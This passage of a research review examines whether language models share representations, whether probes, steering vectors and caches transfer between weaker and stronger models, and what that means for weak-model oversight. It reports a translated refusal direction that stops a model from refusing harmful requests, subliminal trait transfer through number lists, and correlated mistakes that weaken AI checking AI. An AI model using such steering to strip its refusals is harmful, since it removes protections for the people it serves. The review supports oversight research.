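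Next they made the scores depend on distances as well. They rescaled each model's distances and gave a shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two models. Under a lenient rule, which takes off about a tenth of the credit for a 10 per cent difference in length, the neighbour score kept 86 per cent of its original value and the tree-link score kept 83 per cent. Under a strict rule, where a 1 per cent difference cuts the credit to about a third, both kept less than 6 per cent. The rise with model size also flattened for both scores, which is more informative than the drop in the scores themselves, since any stricter rule would lower them. The rise also flattened in 143 pairs of video and language models.

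In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a framework that ranks these tests by strength. The strongest criterion requires every distance between inputs to be the same in both models. The next, which is the level at which CKA operates, allows one model's distances to be a constant multiple of the other's. The third requires only that the distances fall in the same order from shortest to longest. The framework then branches into two weaker criteria, one requiring each input to have the same nearest neighbours in both models and the other requiring the same spanning tree. Two models that meet a criterion exactly also meet the weaker ones beneath it, but not necessarily the stronger ones, so they can agree fully on neighbours and still score badly on CKA.

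The framework also shows why the spanning tree is weaker evidence about global structure than it seems. Every such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs that Shi and colleagues examined, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links two models shared. The other links, which join the small clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but showed no clear trend with model size. Most of the spanning-tree evidence for global convergence therefore repeats the evidence about nearest neighbours.

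Image and language models differ in which inputs they place further apart. If they ranked all distances in the same order and only stretched the scale differently, CKA would be misleadingly low. Shi and colleagues checked this by trying to predict one model's distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with a curve of any shape that never falls. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the disagreement than the line did.

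None of these criteria tests whether one model's representations can be translated into another's. As in the earlier example of model D, translation can be easy even when two models agree only weakly on distances, provided both models contain the same distinctions.

### Agreement in small and large comparison sets

A nearest neighbour is only the closest input available. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other photograph of a vehicle, so an image model and a language model can easily agree on it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the original experiment mostly measured this kind of easy agreement. Their co-authors include Alexei Efros, the critic whom Quanta Magazine had interviewed. With millions of images to choose from, an image model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks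 a caption that names the same make of car, so their choices don't match even though both are sensible.

To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger collections. They removed near-duplicates, which would have been easy matches. The table gives mKNN between DINOv2, an image model, and OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model.

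| Comparison set | One neighbour (k = 1) | Ten neighbours (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

With ten neighbours, the two models went from sharing more than one in ten to fewer than one in a hundred. Pairs of the same kind agreed far more in the large collections, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62 for two language models (OpenLLaMA with 3 and 13 billion parameters) and two image models (DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP). Agreement is therefore still possible in larger sets, which reveal finer differences between images and text.

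The score for images and text stayed stable as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of its size. In a set of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours per image, which amounts to a broad category. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1 per cent, so one objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis is that the "local" agreement that survived the correction was already coarse. Koepke and colleagues suggest that this local agreement and the global agreement that disappeared both reflect the same coarse overlap.

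Shi and colleagues accept part of this but interpret the collapse differently. If k stays fixed while the set grows, the neighbours get closer to each input, so the test becomes harder. They conclude that this change of scale causes at least part of the fall. In their experiment, the typical mKNN between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images. The score fell by about a third each time the set doubled, whereas the score for unrelated models would halve. Pairs of image models lost about 14 per cent per doubling, and pairs of Pythia-410M language models that differed only in their random starting weights lost about 1 per cent.

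The two papers are more compatible than their framing suggests. A change of scale explains why the score can fall, and how fast it falls for each kind of pair indicates how well the models in that pair agree on fine distinctions. Image and language models agree poorly on these distinctions.

Some of the disagreement between image and language models might arise because short captions leave out some of what an image shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. They measured agreement by how similarly two models rank the distances between inputs. Agreement between image and language models rose with caption length, but stopped rising at about 100 to 250 words. Over all the photographs, an image model and a language model reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two image models. By CKA, another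 measure of similarity, they reached 83 to 92 per cent.

The difference reflects CKA's bias towards high-variance directions. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each model, the rank correlation between image and language models was 0.75. With all directions included, it dropped to 0.55. Each model ordered the inputs consistently along the weaker directions, so these were not noise, but the order differed between models.

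Richer descriptions stopped narrowing the gap, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap lies in how the models organise information. That is plausible, but even a 500-word caption leaves out much of a photograph, and Gemini selected which details to include. Past some length, the captions may have stopped adding relevant detail.

They also found that the mKNN score fell when they added several captions per image, or several images per caption, because the closest match to an image was often another image with the same caption. Part of any low score on realistic data may therefore come from unequal numbers of images and captions rather than from the models.

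### Newer and better models

The size of the comparison set also affects whether similarity rises with capability. Koepke and colleagues replicated Huh and colleagues' finding that stronger language models agree more with DINOv2 when they used 1,024 images and ten nearest neighbours. The trend disappeared with a million images and ten neighbours, but returned when they used 1 per cent of the million images as neighbours. More capable models thus agreed more with DINOv2 about broad groups of images, but not about which images closely resemble each other.

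They then tested whether the original trend had continued. They compared DINOv2 with 55 language models, from BLOOMZ to recent releases, using the original set of 1,024 images. They fitted a line to the models that Huh and colleagues had tested, then used it to predict the similarity of models that outperform Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark. Llama-3-70B was the strongest of the original models. The result depended on how they measured capability.

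On four tests of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, the line fit the newer models worse than their own average did. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was between −1.75 and −0.58. The newer models' similarity to DINOv2 had levelled off while their test scores kept improving. Excluding models with further training after the initial text prediction did not change this. On two measures closer to text prediction itself, the trend partly continued, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49, though recent models are approaching the top score on those measures.

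Under the convergence view, similarity should level off like this when only one side improves, so DINOv2 may be setting the limit. Similarity levelled off against all four sizes of DINOv2, so using a slightly larger image model doesn't remove the limit. But all four models belong to one family, and the captions stayed the same too. Koepke and colleagues leave to future work the case where both sides improve. Their result is evidence against a steady rise in similarity with any fixed image model, but it provides little evidence about whether capable language models are becoming more like each other.

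In smaller experiments with other kinds of data, stronger language models had representations slightly more similar to a video model's, but no more similar to an audio model's. The audio captions were very short, which may have hidden a trend.

Another way to avoid the effect of size is to follow the same models through training, since their width and depth don't change. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, did this with programs that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action. The programs had the same basic design but received their images through different image models. Over ten rounds of training in five environments, most of the programs that used transformer image models became more alike by mKNN. Those that used ResNet, an older design, did not converge with them. Similarity was partly independent of how well a program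 could plan, and it did not rise steadily in longer training. Models can therefore become more alike by learning the same task, even if their similarity doesn't track their ability.

### Weaker and stronger language models

Most of the evidence that similarity rises with capability comes from comparing language models with image models. These models receive different inputs, so their similarity depends on how much a caption conveys, whereas two language models can read the same text. The results for images are compatible with two language models having similar representations at every level of ability, or with their representations diverging as one of them improves.

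Koepke and colleagues' baseline comparisons come closest to the case that matters for oversight. In the large collections, the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA still shared a substantial part of its ten nearest neighbours with the 13-billion-parameter version, but the two belong to the same family, so this is close to a best case. In the ImageNet experiment, six language models from different families ranked the distances between captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so on these texts they agreed about fine distinctions as well as broad ones.

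The similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 is far higher than the average of 0.53 that Wu and Khosla found for web sentences. The texts probably account for much of the difference. A single model wrote all the ImageNet captions, so those within a category share a style and much of their vocabulary, whereas web sentences vary far more. The choice of models may also matter. Language models can agree this closely on uniform descriptions of objects, but they may agree much less on other kinds of text.

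Bangachev and colleagues provide some evidence on unequal pairs. They compared 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models, making 435 pairs, and used regression to find which model properties were associated with higher similarity. For language models they always used the middle layer, which avoids the error from searching over layers. Similarity was higher when both models processed text. It also rose with the amount of training data seen by whichever model had seen less, and was higher when the older model was more recent.

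This pattern suggests the weaker model limits the agreement, as the convergence view predicts. The regression can't establish the cause, because newer models also tend to be larger and to train on more data. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the gaps in capability were small by the standards of 2026.

A direct test would pair one fixed language model with increasingly strong ones on the same texts, using layers chosen in advance and measuring similarity over both broad and narrow neighbourhoods. If similarity rose and then levelled off, the result would fit the convergence view. An eventual fall, starting with the narrow neighbourhoods, would point to a barrier that depends on the gap in capability. The baseline pairs show no such fall, but a comparison of models with 3 and 13 billion parameters could not reveal one that begins at a much wider gap or near the frontier.

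## Can content be moved between weaker and stronger language models?

A similarity score doesn't show whether one model's representations are useful to another, so researchers take a feature, probe or steering vector from one language model, translate it and try it in a second. These transfers often work between models of the same family and partly work between families. Most move content that both models already have, so they reveal less about whether a weak model can read what only a strong one has computed.

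### How a transfer works

The experimenter fits an affine map in each direction between a weaker model A and a stronger model B, using their vectors h_A and h_B for the same text:

h_A P + c ≈ h_B  and  h_B R + d ≈ h_A

A steering vector v found in A is a change to A's vectors, so it becomes vP in B. The constant c drops out because it shifts the vectors before and after the change by the same amount. Moving a probe w from A to B uses R instead. The probe scores A's vector as h_A·w, so the experimenter converts B's vector into A's space and computes (h_B R + d)·w. This equals applying the probe Rw directly to B's vector, plus the constant d·w. Moving a whole SAE uses both maps, because R brings B's vector into A's space, where the SAE finds the features, and P carries the rebuilt vector back.

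This procedure is limited as a way to read a stronger model, because the experimenter fits R to predict A's vectors and R keeps only what helps with that prediction. Suppose B's vectors record that an animal is a dog and also its breed, while A's record only that it is a dog. The breed doesn't help to predict A's vector, so the best R gives it a weight of zero. Even a perfect map would only turn B's vector into the one A would have computed by itself.

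### Steering vectors and probes

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and similar training data draw on one universal set of features, and that each model's representation space is a projection of a larger shared space. Under this hypothesis, if two models activate the same features to the same degree on a given text, an affine map connects their vectors.

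They tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. After fitting a map on general text, they computed a refusal direction as the difference between the average vectors for 128 ordinary requests and 128 harmful ones. The translated direction stopped the receiving model from refusing harmful requests about as well as a direction learned on that model. They report this for translation from either model to the other, though each measurement used only 15 responses. On multiple-choice tests of behaviour, steering the 9B model with vectors translated from the 2B model gave much the same results as steering it with its own.

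Their direct evidence for universal features is weaker. They used a linear map to predict the 2B model's 16,384 SAE feature directions from the 9B model's. The total error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices, but unrelated directions would give about the same error if each has length 1, as SAE training usually ensures. The square root of their summed squared lengths would then be √16,384, or 128. The 9B model's directions have 3,584 numbers each, so a linear map from them would explain 3,584/16,384, or 22 per cent, of the squared length by chance, leaving an error of 128 × √0.78, or about 113. The feature numbering in the two SAEs is also independent, so there is no reason for feature 50 in one to match feature 50 in the other. The case for the hypothesis therefore depends on the steering results.

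Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between models' unembedding vectors, without running any text through the models. A model compares these vectors with its final internal vector to score each possible next token. Adding a token's unembedding vector to the internal vectors makes that token more likely, so a map between two models' unembeddings might also translate steering vectors. They fitted the map on 100,000 tokens and used it to move steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, between Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In most cases the moved vectors had effects similar to the originals, and transfers from larger to smaller models worked too. Vectors that reduce toxic language also moved between four sizes of GPT-2.

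Lee and colleagues compared the angles between the vectors for 20,000 tokens in models of different sizes. The patterns matched closely in GPT-2 and in the unembeddings of Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, but not in Gemma 2. Yet Bello and colleagues moved steering vectors between two Gemma 2 models using a map fitted to internal vectors. A poor match between token vectors therefore doesn't rule out translation deeper in the network.

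Chen and colleagues also used this Gemma pair to transfer steering vectors that change the language of a model's answers. The vectors worked well on average, but the results fell into two groups, with some languages transferring almost fully and others hardly at all. More common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Bello and colleagues add that another group, working at the same time, had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

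These transfers are all between models in the same family. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested transfer between families using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted maps on neutral text for all six ordered pairs of models, then used them to move probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment. The moved probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if a model's own probe ranks a true answer above a false one 97 per cent of the time and a moved probe does so 90 per cent of the time, the moved probe keeps 40 of the 47 points above chance, or 85 per cent. Moved steering vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and in 11 of 12 comparisons they kept a smaller share than the probes did.

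Part of the probes' advantage comes from the scoring scale, because the original probes already had near-perfect scores. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and still did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the loss in steering. Broad concepts of this kind can be moved between model families. But the three models are close in size, so the experiment doesn't show how a large capability gap would affect the results.

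### Which features carry over

Chen and colleagues moved probes and whole SAEs between models, as well as steering vectors. On eight simple classification tasks, they translated Pythia-160M's vectors into the space of Pythia-70M and applied probes trained on the smaller model. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. A weaker model's tools can therefore be used to read a stronger model on questions that both can answer.

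The SAEs worked less well at first. In the move from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. The map R squeezes the larger model's vectors into fewer dimensions, and the SAE can't detect anything that R discards. A moved SAE was still a useful starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from the smaller model's version explained about 90 per cent of the variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than one that started from random numbers. This figure includes the computation needed to fit the map but not to produce the models' vectors. For small SAEs, fitting the map took more computation than it saved.

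To see which kinds of feature carry over, Chen and colleagues had another language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the topic. A list of fruit someone bought might become a list of pets someone fostered. They classed features that were active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural and the rest as semantic. They then moved the features from GPT-2-small to GPT-2-medium and measured how similarly each one contributed to predicting the next token in the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while many semantic features transferred very well and many others badly.

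Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the structural core changes little. This would fit the view that systems share broad categories and differ in detail. But the experiment tracks only features found in the smaller model, so it can't show what the larger model adds.

A feature can also keep its old role and gain a new one. One feature in GPT-2-small turns off an attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens. When moved to GPT-2-medium, the feature still turned off a head but also turned on another. Someone who relied on the label from the smaller model would miss the second effect.

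### Does transfer get worse as the gap widens?

The stitching experiments by Chen and colleagues allow a rough check. The table gives each combination's next-token prediction error (lower is better).

| Pair | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Weaker model's vectors in the stronger | Stronger model's vectors in the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
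| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

No stitched combination did better than the weaker model alone. Bansal and colleagues did improve weaker image classifiers by stitching, probably because they trained their maps to produce correct answers, which let the maps carry over useful extra content. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to reproduce the receiving model's own vectors, so even a perfect map would leave the weaker Pythia model with its usual error of 3.60.

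The stronger model's vectors added 0.61, 0.28 and 0.21 to the weaker model's own error in the three pairs. The gap in ability, measured as the difference between the two models' own errors, falls in the same order, at 0.46, 0.30 and 0.16. The gap in parameter count follows the opposite order, with Gemma's the widest and Pythia's the narrowest. When vectors moved from the weaker model to the stronger one, the added error was 0.39, 0.01 and 0.76, which follows neither order. Three pairs with different designs can't establish a trend, but the apparent effect of a wider gap may depend on whether researchers measure it by size or by performance.

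Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, covered more pairs, translating in both directions between seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their map is more flexible than an affine one because it builds each layer of the receiving model from a mixture of the sender's layers that changes with the input.

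| Direction | Translated vector closest to the correct one | Accuracy of the receiving model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sizes | 0.833 | 0.683 |
| Larger to smaller | 0.847 | 0.658 |
| Smaller to larger | 0.808 | 0.693 |

The first score is the share of test prompts for which the translated vector was closer to the receiving model's vector for the same prompt than to its vector for any other prompt. The second measures how well a probe trained to detect false answers worked on translated vectors, where 0.5 is chance. Both scores differ little between directions of translation, or between equal and unequal pairs. The first test is easy, however, because the topic alone would often be enough to tell prompts apart.

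Sudakov and colleagues fitted a separate linear map for each pair of layers, but the maps matched only 54% to 63% of the vectors correctly, so affine maps may understate how much two models share. However, they had only about 1,000 training conversations, and fitting a linear map between vectors with thousands of numbers may take more data.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) avoids the problem of size by comparing each model before and after it was trained to reason. The study fitted a mathematical description of how each model's internal vectors change as it generates text, then used it to predict the other model's vectors. In every setting, the original model's description lost more accuracy on the reasoning model than the reasoning model's description lost on the original. We would expect this if training to reason adds patterns to a model while preserving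 most of the old ones.

### A small explainer reads larger models

The most direct test of a weaker model reading stronger ones is Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, published in November. Vitenko trained an explainer on Qwen3-1.7B and used it to read Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The larger models were also more capable. On 128 competition mathematics problems, the 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameter models solved 50, 73 and 77 per cent respectively.

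The explainer is a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which the first describes a vector in words and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. The explainer scored 0.632 on vectors from Qwen3-1.7B, where 1 means a perfect reconstruction and 0 means the error is as large as the vectors' spread around their average.

To read a larger model, Vitenko mapped its vector into the 1.7B model's space, had the explainer describe and rebuild it, and mapped the result back. The table compares this with three other ways of predicting the larger model's vector.

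| Starting point | Explained in words? | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model's vector | Yes | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| 1.7B model's vector for the same text | Yes | 0.318 | 0.374 |
| Larger model's vector | No | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| 1.7B model's vector for the same text | No | 0.437 | 0.500 |

Descriptions of the small model's vectors predicted the larger models' vectors almost as well as descriptions of the larger models' own vectors did. Access to the larger model improved the score by only 0.016 and 0.012, so almost everything in the descriptions was information about the text that the small model had also computed. The first row therefore doesn't show that the explainer reads more than half as much of the larger models as of its own.

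Without converting the vectors into words, access to the larger model's vector raised the score by 0.147 and 0.186. The maps had therefore preserved some information specific to the larger models, but the explainer put very little of it into words, probably in part because it was trained only on the 1.7B model's vectors. The maps are also designed to reproduce those vectors, which makes them less likely to preserve information that only the larger model has computed. An adapter trained to answer questions from the larger model's vectors, like the one in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, might recover more.

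Vitenko also tested whether the descriptions reveal differences in what the models are about to do. At about 964 paragraph breaks in solutions to mathematics problems, the small and large models had the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting the solution. Differences between the two descriptions correlated only weakly with this difference, at 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model. Comparing the vectors directly gave correlations of 0.38 and 0.17.

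The two tests gave conflicting results on the effect of a wider capability gap. Reconstruction was better for the 30B model than for the 8B, but the descriptions revealed less about the 30B model's behaviour. Vector width may explain the better reconstruction, since the 30B model's vectors have 2,048 numbers, as many as the small model's, while the 8B model's have 4,096. The less revealing descriptions would be expected if a wider gap made transfer harder, but the margins of error overlap and there are only two larger models. The explainer was also poor at reading reasoning in all three models. On vectors from the middle of worked solutions, it scored 0.304 on its own model, 0.233 on the 8B and 0.275 on the 30B.

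Moving a steering direction was much easier. Vitenko edited the explainer's descriptions at 35 points in a single solution to build a direction that makes the 1.7B model less likely to recheck its work. Vitenko then mapped this direction into larger models and tuned its strength for each. On 400 mathematics problems, it shortened the output of models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters by 30 to 35 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the 1.7B model. The larger models' accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer, so the maps alone don't explain the effect.

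Bello and colleagues asked whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. Vitenko's largest model has almost 140 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a wide gap in size doesn't prevent steering within a model family. On the competition problems, steering lowered the larger models' accuracy by 3.2 to 5.6 percentage points, less than the 7.0 points lost by the 1.7B model. But the small and large models all recheck their work, so the steering relied only on a habit they already shared. A weak overseer may be able to change a behaviour it shares with a strong model without being able to read what is new in the strong model.

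### A close match that the receiver can't use

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to transfer a model's internal state as it processed a particular question, rather than a general habit. They used a linear map to translate the state from Pythia-160M, then inserted the result into Pythia-410M. The 396 questions required combining several facts from a passage. The map seemed excellent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 between the translated vectors and the receiver's own, where 1 means the same direction.

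| What the receiver had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 8.8% |
| Question and a written message from the sender | 8.3% |
| Passage and question, with the translated vectors added weakly | 9.3% |
| Passage and question, with translated vectors replacing its own | 0.3% |
| The same, with the vectors' length corrected | 0.8% |

Adding the translated vectors at low strength produced a gain within the margin of error, and replacing the receiver's vectors with them destroyed its performance. Reinserting the receiver's own vectors did no harm, so the insertion procedure didn't cause the failure. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short because Zhang and Xin had trained the map on vectors scaled to length 1, but correcting this barely helped. Translated vectors from the wrong questions performed about as badly as those from the right ones.

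A cosine similarity of 0.97 may be less impressive than it sounds, because a language model's vectors often point in similar directions whatever the input. A map can therefore score highly by reproducing what the vectors have in common while losing what distinguishes one question from another.

The lack of improvement is not very informative. The receiver already had the passage, it rarely answered correctly, and the sender was the weaker model. The sender's written messages didn't help either, so it may have had nothing useful to pass on. The damage from replacement is better evidence, because it shows that a close match by one measure doesn't guarantee that the receiver can use the result. Replacement did work in the stitched GPT-2 models, but Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to vectors of normal length and tested next-token prediction, which is more forgiving than answering a question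 that takes several steps.

### Exchanging internal vectors directly

Zhang and Xin suggest that useful communication probably requires training the map based on what the receiver can do with its output. Several groups took this approach in 2026, mostly with the key-value cache. As a transformer processes text, each layer stores two vectors in this cache for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant, then draws on their values. The cache is a record of the text that the model can use directly.

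According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, but different models generally need a learned conversion. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found a similar divide when information passed through training data. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for cats, writes lists of numbers, and a student model picks up the trait by training on them. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on numbers from a teacher built on the same model, the share of answers showing the trait rose by 65.7 percentage points. For students from the same family with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, the change was between −3.7 and +0.7 points. A signal that depends on one model's coordinates has little effect on a model with different ones.

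*Think Before You Speak* (2026) seems to be an exception. It took weighted averages of the caches of two Qwen3 models of different sizes, without any trained conversion. The receiver's performance improved whether the sender was larger or smaller, and sometimes exceeded that of either model alone. The models must have the same tokenizer and cache dimensions. The result is surprising because separately trained models should have unrelated coordinates. If the gain comes from reading the sender's cache, it should disappear when that cache is computed from an unrelated text.

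Other methods learn the conversion through training and can work between model families. *Draft-KV* (2026) describes an earlier system, Cache-to-Cache, that translates the sender's cache, merges it with the receiver's and learns which layers to include. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) combines several translators, on the grounds that a single one may not have enough capacity for models with different designs.

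A receiver can succeed at a task without having read the sender's cache. When a method merges two caches for the same text, the receiver's performance may come mostly from its own cache. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) gives two models different pieces of the evidence, so the receiver has to get the missing facts from the other model's cache. "Draft-KV" trains the receiver to reconstruct text from the sender's vectors before using them for a task. With a weak receiver and a strong sender, these two designs could test whether the weak model can recover something it could not have worked out from the text by itself, which affine maps mostly can't test.

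## Do systems with similar representations cooperate better and err alike?

AI systems that work together usually exchange text, not internal vectors. Similar representations could still help them cooperate, since a model should be able to predict its partner more easily if both relate words and ideas in much the same way. Similar representations could also cause both models to make the same mistakes, which would be a problem if one is supposed to check the other. The evidence on both points comes from correlations across many open models.

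### Games between pairs of models

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, paired 23 open language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters from eight families. This gave 276 pairs, including each model with a copy of itself. To measure similarity, they ran 1,000 passages of general text through every model and recorded the last token's vector at each layer. They then computed CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and averaged the results.

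Each pair played four games that test cooperation. In the word-guessing game, one model picks a word beginning with a given letter and gives a one-word hint, and the other guesses the word. There is one round for each letter of the alphabet. In one round, Falcon3-10B chose "moon" and gave the hint "night", and GPT-OSS-20B guessed "midnight". GPT-OSS-20B did better with a copy of itself, which guessed "mystery" from the hint "puzzle".

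The other games last five rounds, and after each round both models see the other's choice and reasoning. In the public goods game, each model starts with $100 and decides how much to put into a shared pot, which grows by 30 per cent before the two models split it equally. A model gets back 65 cents of each dollar it contributes, so it earns the most by giving nothing, but the pair earns the most if both give everything. In divide-a-dollar, each model demands part of a dollar, and neither gets anything if the demands total more than a dollar. In the Keynesian beauty contest, each model picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two-thirds of the average of the two numbers.

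For each game, Potter and colleagues fitted a line relating the score to CKA. They allowed each model its own average level, so that a pair would not look cooperative just because one member was good at the game. The table gives the predicted scores for the least similar pair (CKA 0.106) and the most similar pair (CKA 0.92).

| Game | Least similar pair | Most similar pair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
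| Word guessing, correct guesses out of 26 | 9.0 | 14.8 | +66% |
| Public goods, final money per model | $154 | $197 | +27% |
| Divide-a-dollar, total per model | $1.52 | $1.87 | +24% |
| Beauty contest, points out of 500 | 421 | 436 | +4% |

The effect of similarity was weakest in the beauty contest, where the only stable outcome is for both models to choose zero, regardless of partner. It disappeared there once Potter and colleagues accounted for how far apart the two models' numbers were. In the public goods game and divide-a-dollar, the effect remained intact after the same correction.

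Similar pairs produced less varied writing. In four writing tasks, both models brainstormed, read each other's ideas and then wrote their own answers. Potter and colleagues counted how many of ten attempts were distinct. For haiku about a whale and a walnut tree, the predicted number fell from 5.6 for the least similar pair to 2.8 for the most similar. For stories about a girl and her dog, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Writing quality, as scored by a separate model, showed no clear trend. With a similar partner, a model's final text also stayed closer to what it wrote from its own ideas alone, as one would expect when the partner contributes few new ideas.

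### What the correlation could mean

A gap in ability between the two models does not explain these results. The trends remained when Potter and colleagues accounted for the difference in the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Similarity was still the strongest predictor of both cooperation and novelty when they combined the games and accounted for whether the models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size.

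The size of the effect in that analysis is hard to judge. Going from the least to the most similar pair raised cooperation by 0.06 standard deviations. If Potter and colleagues standardised each game separately, the effect is very small. If they standardised all the games together, the figure mostly reflects the public goods game and the beauty contest, which have by far the largest scores.

The main score was raw CKA, which wide vectors inflate. This seems to matter little here, because the unbiased version gave almost the same slopes (7.16 instead of 7.23 for word guessing). Both versions give most weight to high-variance directions, and one result suggests that this may have distorted the scores. The least similar pair was Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, two sizes of the same model family, even though pairs from one family usually scored higher than others. These two are unlikely to have less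 in common than any two models from different companies, and a few directions with very large variance could produce such a low score.

Potter and colleagues observed similarity but did not manipulate it, so something else, most obviously shared training, may cause both the similarity and the cooperation. Li and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers on identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits and changed only the labels. Similarity, measured by CKA, was higher when the two models had to name more of the same properties, so a shared task can raise similarity even when the data stay the same.

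Language models with similar training would probably develop similar habits with words. Two models might produce "moon" first when asked for a word beginning with "m", and the guesser could then succeed with little help from the hint. Potter and colleagues argue that similarity need not help in this game, because giving a hint and interpreting one are different skills. They are different skills, but a shared default word makes both less necessary. Rounds without a hint would measure how much of the score comes from such habits. A stronger test would train models of equal ability with different amounts of overlap and then have them play.

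When Potter and colleagues divided each model's layers into thirds, similarity in the first third had the strongest relationship with both cooperation and novelty. They suggest that the models benefit from a shared grasp of words and basic meanings. If so, the result has little bearing on the barrier view, which concerns advanced concepts that a model presumably builds in later layers. The models also communicated only in text, so their success doesn't show that either could recover the content of the other's vectors.

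### Do mistakes grow more alike as models improve?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. Two accurate models agree mostly by being right, so counting how often they agree would be misleading. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), discounts this shared accuracy.

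On a multiple-choice question, a language model gives each option a probability. The observed agreement, A, is how often two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its probabilities. The expected agreement, E, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has m options, then

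E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose there are ten options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.9. E is then 0.81, and an observed agreement of 0.85 gives a CAPA of 0.21. For two models at 0.7, E is 0.50, and an observed agreement of 0.60 gives almost the same CAPA, 0.20.

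Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions in 14 subjects, and Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five bins by accuracy and, within each bin, compared only models from different developers, since models from one family would be similar for other reasons. CAPA rose clearly with accuracy on both tests and in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the rise, because CAPA was about the same for easy and hard questions, though slightly higher for the hardest.

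This design varies how capable the models are but keeps the capability gap between compared models small. It shows that similarly capable models make more similar mistakes as they improve, but it doesn't show how a weak model's mistakes compare with a much stronger one's. The models all date from before 2025, so the trend may not continue among the strongest systems of 2026.

The choice of measure makes some difference. Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the models' full sets of probabilities without correcting for accuracy, showed no clear trend. CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. If a model gives its top answer out of ten a probability of 60 per cent, spreads the rest evenly, and has the right top answer 60 per cent of the time, its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is only about 0.24. If it gave the same top answers a probability of 100 per cent, the score would be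 1. The overall rise doesn't depend on confidence, since it also appeared in a version of CAPA that used only each model's chosen answer.

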